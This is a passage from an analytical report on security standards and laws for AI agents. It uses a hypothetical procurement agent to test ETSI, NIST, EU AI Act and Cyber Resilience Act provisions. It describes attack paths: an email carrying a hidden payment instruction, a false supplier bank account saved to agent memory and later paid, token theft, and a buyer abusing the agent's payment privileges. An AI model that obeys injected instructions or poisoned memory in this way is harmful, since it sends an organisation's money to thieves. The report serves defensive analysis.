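Booth and colleagues also ask how an organisation should judge, when an agent gains new tools and data, how sensitive the combined information is and whether the user may see the combined answer. Per-request checks can miss this problem. Suppose a buyer may look up the quantity of steel the company orders and, separately, its total spending on steel. An agent that divides the spending by the quantity reveals the supplier's confidential price, although the buyer was entitled to both figures.

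The proposed scope leaves two gaps that matter for the manufacturer. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not help the procurement agent decide whether to trust an agent claiming to represent the steel supplier. The paper also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, probably because a system that only looks up documents and answers questions takes no action. But agents that act often search documents and saved notes too, and none of the paper's questions concerns protecting those stores.

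The paper comes closest to addressing memory in its plan to track the origin of prompts and input data, so that a policy can consider that origin before the agent acts. If the tracking continued after the agent saved something, the payment system could trace the steel supplier's new account to an email when it checked in June. Booth and colleagues don't say whether the tracking would continue. They do ask how to limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds, and a good answer would have to cover the false records it leaves behind.

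On August 27, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo discussed what NIST had learned from the comments and from talking to people in the industry. NIST's *Back to the Future*, as they called the post, lists five bad habits that organisations are repeating with agents:

- sharing a person's credentials with an agent;
- using keys that don't expire for a long time;
- granting broad access;
- running an agent under an employee's local account;
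- relying too much on human approval.

Running an agent under a local account is popular because it is convenient. A developer installs the agent on a laptop, and it immediately has the developer's files and permissions. It also appears in the logs as the developer, so the company can't tell which of them ran a command. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will keep running agents locally, and suggest putting each agent in a tightly controlled container.

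Their warning about human approval also applies to the joint guidance. They compare an agent that asks too often to an attacker who floods someone's phone with login requests until the person taps "approve". The six agencies list "network egress" (data leaving the organisation's network) as an action that may need a person's approval. Read literally, this would cover every email the procurement agent sends to a supplier, and the staff would soon stop reading the requests. The manufacturer would do better to require approval only when the agent writes to a new recipient or attaches a contract.

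Fisher and Galluzzo also point out that an agent can use the Model Context Protocol to ask the user for information while it works. This helps when an instruction is ambiguous, but the agent could also ask for the user's password and then act as that user. The protocol's rules warn against using such requests for sensitive information.

The post mainly argues that new solutions for agents will rest on practices that identity specialists have refined for decades. This is convincing for shared passwords and permanent keys, where the remedies already exist but organisations have not applied them. These practices help less against memory poisoning, because identity management controls who can make a request, while the thief's bank account details arrive in an email that anyone may send. That may also explain the gap in the joint guidance, which builds on established security practice, because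 access control is one of the oldest parts of that practice.

The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27. In it, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy set out principles for managing agents' identities. NIST plans more posts, formal publications and an online collection of resources.

The table compares the joint guidance with the concept paper and the August post.

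| Document | Identity spoofing | Privilege escalation | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Recommends separate keys for each agent, a trusted registry and fresh proof before privileged calls | Recommends least privilege and a central decision on each request; bans agents from changing their own privileges | No entry; treats memory as a possible way in for attackers and something to monitor |
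| Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | Asks how to identify and authenticate agents, and how to issue and revoke their keys | Asks how to apply least privilege and delegate a user's authority | No mention; the nearest topic is tracking where input data came from |
| NIST, August 2026 | Warns against shared credentials, long-lived keys and agents that run as the user | Recommends narrow, short-lived permissions and warns that agents may find stray credentials | No mention |

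## What do standards and laws require?

The most relevant published standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organisations to limit an AI system's permissions and log its actions. The manufacturer could reasonably claim to meet it and still lose money to the steel fraud, because none of its requirements clearly covers the notes an agent saves for itself. The EU's legal duties to secure high-risk AI systems start in December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't apply to a procurement agent. NIST plans security controls for agents, but its project page listed no draft on October 20, 2026.

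### From advice to legal duty

An organisation can ignore guidance, such as the six agencies' advice on agents, without breaking any rule. A voluntary standard is a more formal set of requirements agreed by a standards body. A company that claims to meet the standard has to meet every requirement that applies to it. Nobody has to make that claim, but a customer can demand it in a contract.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity. This means authorities assume that a product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company can comply another way, but it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

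A legal duty applies whether or not a company has adopted any standard, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

### Where the ETSI standard came from

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a voluntary standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It builds on guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and on the *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice* from the UK's science and technology department, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then reviewed it, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on December 8.

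National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies do not have to follow the standard. Its title, "European Standard", does not make it a harmonised standard. Two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that will support the EU's AI Act.

ETSI sets out thirteen principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and assigns the work to different roles. A Developer creates or adapts the system, a System Operator runs it, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. If the manufacturer built the procurement agent itself, it has all three roles.

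### What the clauses require

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The table separates requirements from recommendations in the clauses most relevant to the three attacks.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Evaluate access control and identify measures to secure models, data and interfaces (5.2.2-1) | |
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, and assess their risks (5.1.2-6) | |
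| Data and inputs | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs (5.1.2-2); check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model (5.2.1-4.1) | |
| Logging | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1); keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3) | Log changes to system prompts and other configuration (5.2.4-3) |
| Monitoring | | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2); monitor internal states where useful (5.4.2-3); watch for changes in behaviour over time (5.4.2-4) |
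| Recovery | Plan for attacks on AI systems (5.2.1-3) | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |

The company therefore has to keep a log, but ETSI only recommends that anyone read it.

The rule on permissions (5.1.2-6) comes close to least privilege, but it bases access on the functions of the whole system rather than on the current task. Because the procurement agent can approve payments, its service account could keep that permission even while it looks up a delivery date for a buyer. ETSI names least privilege only in clause 5.2.2-3, which covers the separate environments where developers build and tune models.

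Identity gets even less attention. No clause requires an agent to have its own identity, or requires a payment system to check which user is behind a request. Clause 5.2.1-2 requires organisations to "authenticate" their assets, but this seems to mean confirming that an asset such as a model file is genuine. A company could use the clause on access control to justify a separate key for each agent, but it could also review its access control, decide that one shared service account is appropriate, and record that decision.

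### Does the standard cover agent memory?

ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that puts malicious data into "training datasets". The thief's bank account never enters a training dataset, so the clauses on poisoned data don't cover it. Those clauses require developers to document where public training data came from (5.2.4-2), and recommend that they also record its web address and the date they obtained it (5.2.4-2.1). A similar record for each supplier note would serve as a provenance label.

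The clause on checking data (5.2.1-4.1) comes closer. It requires organisations to check and sanitise data and inputs when they design the model, and again when they revise it in response to "user feedback or continuous learning". Saving a note doesn't revise the model, so on the plain wording the company has no duty under this clause to check each note as the agent saves it. An assessor could still argue that an agent that saves notes is learning continuously.

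Some broader clauses may still apply. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and the supplier notes become an input when the runtime retrieves them. The duty to withstand such attacks (5.1.2-2) therefore arguably covers the false account in June. Organisations also have to list their assets (5.2.1-1), then secure them and manage their versions (5.2.1-2). A company that lists the supplier notes would have to protect them, but ETSI doesn't define "assets", so a company might leave the notes out without noticing.

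The manufacturer's finance department could also act as Data Custodian and specify that the agent may not save bank account numbers. However, ETSI only recommends that developers verify that they have built in the Data Custodian's controls (5.1.4-4). The standard allows a company to protect agent memory well, but doesn't clearly require it to do so.

ETSI has since presented the standard as a starting point for agents. The programme for its October 2026 security conference included a talk by Scott Cadzow, a long-standing contributor, called *EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI*. The four documents featured on the page of ETSI's AI security committee, *TC SAI*, cover computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI, but none is specifically about agents.

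The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is also working on the subject. Its security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, calls agentic AI a "first-order security and trust topic" in *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). The group defines an agent as software that acts "on behalf of users", which raises the question of whose permissions the agent should have.

### NIST's planned controls for agents

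NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together. NIST does not require organisations to use them.

NIST's work on the overlays is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to release a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June. It also put the volume on agents last of five and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST renamed the project COSIS in October 2026 because of the executive order on terminology, according to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence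 Systems*. As of October 20, the only overlay text on the page was the January outline, which covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants.

A company does not need to wait, because the controls already exist. The next table shows how some of the controls that NIST selected or proposed for predictive AI apply to the procurement agent.

| Control | Possible use for the procurement agent |
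|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The payment system refuses a payment if the buyer who asked for it may not approve payments |
| AC-6, least privilege | The agent gets permission to pay only for tasks that need it |
| SC-23, session authenticity | The bookkeeping agent rejects messages from a program posing as the procurement agent |
| SI-10, input validation | The memory tool refuses a bank account that comes from an unconfirmed source |
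| SI-7, integrity | Staff receive an alert if someone edits the supplier notes without permission |
| SR-4, provenance | Each note keeps a record of where its contents came from |
| AU-2 and SI-4, logging and monitoring | The company records what the agent saves and retrieves, and looks for unusual activity |

Not all of these uses are obvious from the catalogue. SR-4 belongs to a group of controls on supply chains, so a security team might apply it to purchased software and overlook supplier notes. SI-7 would miss the steel fraud, because the runtime had permission to save the thief's details. An overlay for agents could explain both points.

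NIST's outline is already clearer about identity than ETSI's standard. The outline's text on least privilege includes AI agents among the "non-human identities" that should have minimal access. It also suggests giving several kinds of AI service unique, unshared identities and limiting service accounts to specific data and computers.

However, NIST chooses controls based on the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, which has no entry for identity spoofing, privilege escalation or memory poisoning. If it did the same for agents, it could miss controls needed against these attacks. The draft of a new edition, which NIST released in November, would be a better starting point because it has a separate index of attacks on agents.

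### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Paying a company's invoices is not among them, so the procurement agent would probably fall outside Article 15. If the manufacturer also used the agent to rank job applicants, Article 15 would probably apply.

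These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts.

Even where Article 15 applies, its wording fits some of the three attacks better than others. The Act lists data poisoning, which it ties to training data, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction in a supplier's email fits the second description. A false bank account retrieved from memory could fit too, although following a note that appears trustworthy may not count as a mistake. The wording applies less clearly to a buyer who gets the agent to approve a payment, because an employee with a valid login may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

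Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. An agent's memory can create such a loop, as when the record of a fraudulent payment makes the false account look established. But the paragraph is about biased outputs, and applying it to fraudulent bank details would stretch its wording.

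CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has the number prEN 18282. For each of five threats, it sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with components that developers use in training;
- adversarial attacks, which use misleading inputs;
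- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Another clause covers threats to generative AI, including language models. No heading mentions identity, permissions or agent memory. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, which may explain why it has no section on permissions. That division works for a stolen password, but a confused deputy attack involves both subjects, because the attacker abuses conventional permissions by manipulating a model.

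The draft does include a clause on what testers should assume an attacker knows. This could matter a lot, because attackers who adapted to a defence often beat systems that had resisted standard attacks.

Germany's standards body took comments on the draft until July 15, 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the draft's catalogue entry gives January 12, 2027 as its publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI Act standards. A standard that passes the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the committee uses the fast track for this draft, gaps reported during the comment period could remain in the first edition.

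Outsiders may find this process hard to follow. On November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The draft costs at least €149.80 from DIN.

So far, companies can get a presumption of conformity for a different part of the Act, which covers quality management for high-risk AI. The Official Journal cited the standard for this, EN 18286, in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company that follows EN 18286 shows that it has a sound process for managing its AI systems, but it still has to show separately that those systems can resist an attack.

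### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, with or without AI. It would apply to a supplier that sells agent software, but not to an agent the manufacturer builds for its own use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, suppliers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027.

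Its wording suits agents well. Products have to prevent unauthorised access through suitable controls, such as authentication and access management. They also have to protect the integrity of stored data against changes that the user has not authorised. Unlike ETSI's definition of data poisoning, this requirement applies whether or not the data was used for training, so it can cover agent memory. Deciding what the user has authorised is difficult. A supplier of agent software could argue that the manufacturer agreed to let the agent save notes, and the manufacturer could reply that this did not authorise an outsider to choose their content.

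In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had started the approval process for seventeen standards supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The first European standard supporting the Act followed on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC 27090, which addresses security threats to AI systems. It is guidance, so a company could not be certified against it as it can against ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security.

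| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Published in December 2025 |
| NIST overlays for agents | Voluntary controls | No draft listed on October 20, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duty for high-risk AI | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18282 | Draft meant to become a harmonised standard | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Legal duty for products sold in the EU | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
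| ISO/IEC 27090 | International guidance | Reached the draft stage by 2025 |

### Checking the procurement agent against the ETSI standard

Suppose the manufacturer meets every applicable "shall" in EN 304 223 but none of the recommendations. It would have to assess the risk of letting the service account approve payments, test the agent's security before release, log what the agent and its users do, and prepare a recovery plan. The table shows what could still go wrong.

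| Attack | What the company has done | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's token | Reviewed its access control (5.2.2-1) | The token works from the thief's laptop, because no clause requires a token tied to the agent's own key |
| A buyer tells the agent to pay an invoice | Limited the account to what the agent's functions require (5.1.2-6) | The agent pays, because payment is one of its functions and no clause requires a check on the buyer |
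| An email contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account | Tested the agent against attacks of this kind (5.1.2-2 and 5.2.5-1) | A differently worded instruction succeeds |
| The agent saves a false bank account in March | Checked data and inputs when it designed the system (5.2.1-4.1) | The agent retrieves the account in June and pays the thief |

In all four cases the log would help investigators afterwards, but nobody has to look at it before the money is gone.

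In the third and fourth cases, a company that had tested its agent seriously could make a good case that it complied with clause 5.1.2-2. The clause sets no pass mark, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls (5.1.3-4). A strict assessor could object that an agent that pays a thief has plainly failed to withstand an attack. By that standard, hardly any agent that reads outside email could comply, since competitors hijacked every model in Gray Swan's public contest.

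A thorough assessor might catch all four problems when analysing threats and managing risks, as 5.1.3-1 requires. ETSI's references for that principle include OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which both cover attacks on agents. But the examples in the clause itself are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data. A team that worked only from those examples would focus on the model and could miss the payment system and the supplier notes.

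### Should standards name specific attacks?

Defenders of general wording usually argue that AI changes faster than standards do. ETSI's text took eight months to go from technical specification to European Standard, and agents changed considerably in that time. A clause about supplier notes might soon be out of date, but a general duty to analyse threats covers a new attack as soon as security teams know about it. Detailed lists can also encourage companies to do only what is listed.

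NIST likewise describes its Risk Management Framework, the process by which agencies select controls, as technology neutral, so that organisations can apply it to any kind of system without changing it. It puts the specific advice in overlays. ETSI also has a separate guide with worked examples. Those it mentions publicly include a fraud detector, a law firm's research tool and, closest to an agent, a hospital chatbot that schedules appointments. The draft from CEN and CENELEC also allows flexibility. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure, as long as it justifies the choice in writing.

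A particular token format could be obsolete in a few years, which is a good argument against requiring one in a standard. But leaving out such details depends on someone writing them in other documents, and so far neither NIST's overlays nor ETSI's published examples give organisations much help with agents.

The argument doesn't justify the gap on memory, because the ETSI standard is not neutral enough there. It defines data poisoning in terms of training datasets, which ties the definition to one way of building AI systems. A more general clause could require organisations to check any data the system will rely on later, whenever the system stores it, and to record its source. That would cover both training data and supplier notes.

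A rule to prevent the confused deputy problem can also be written without naming a technology. Forbidding a system that acts for a user from exceeding that user's permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing file decades ago. If the manufacturer buys its next agent from a supplier, it can write both rules into the contract without waiting for ETSI to add them.
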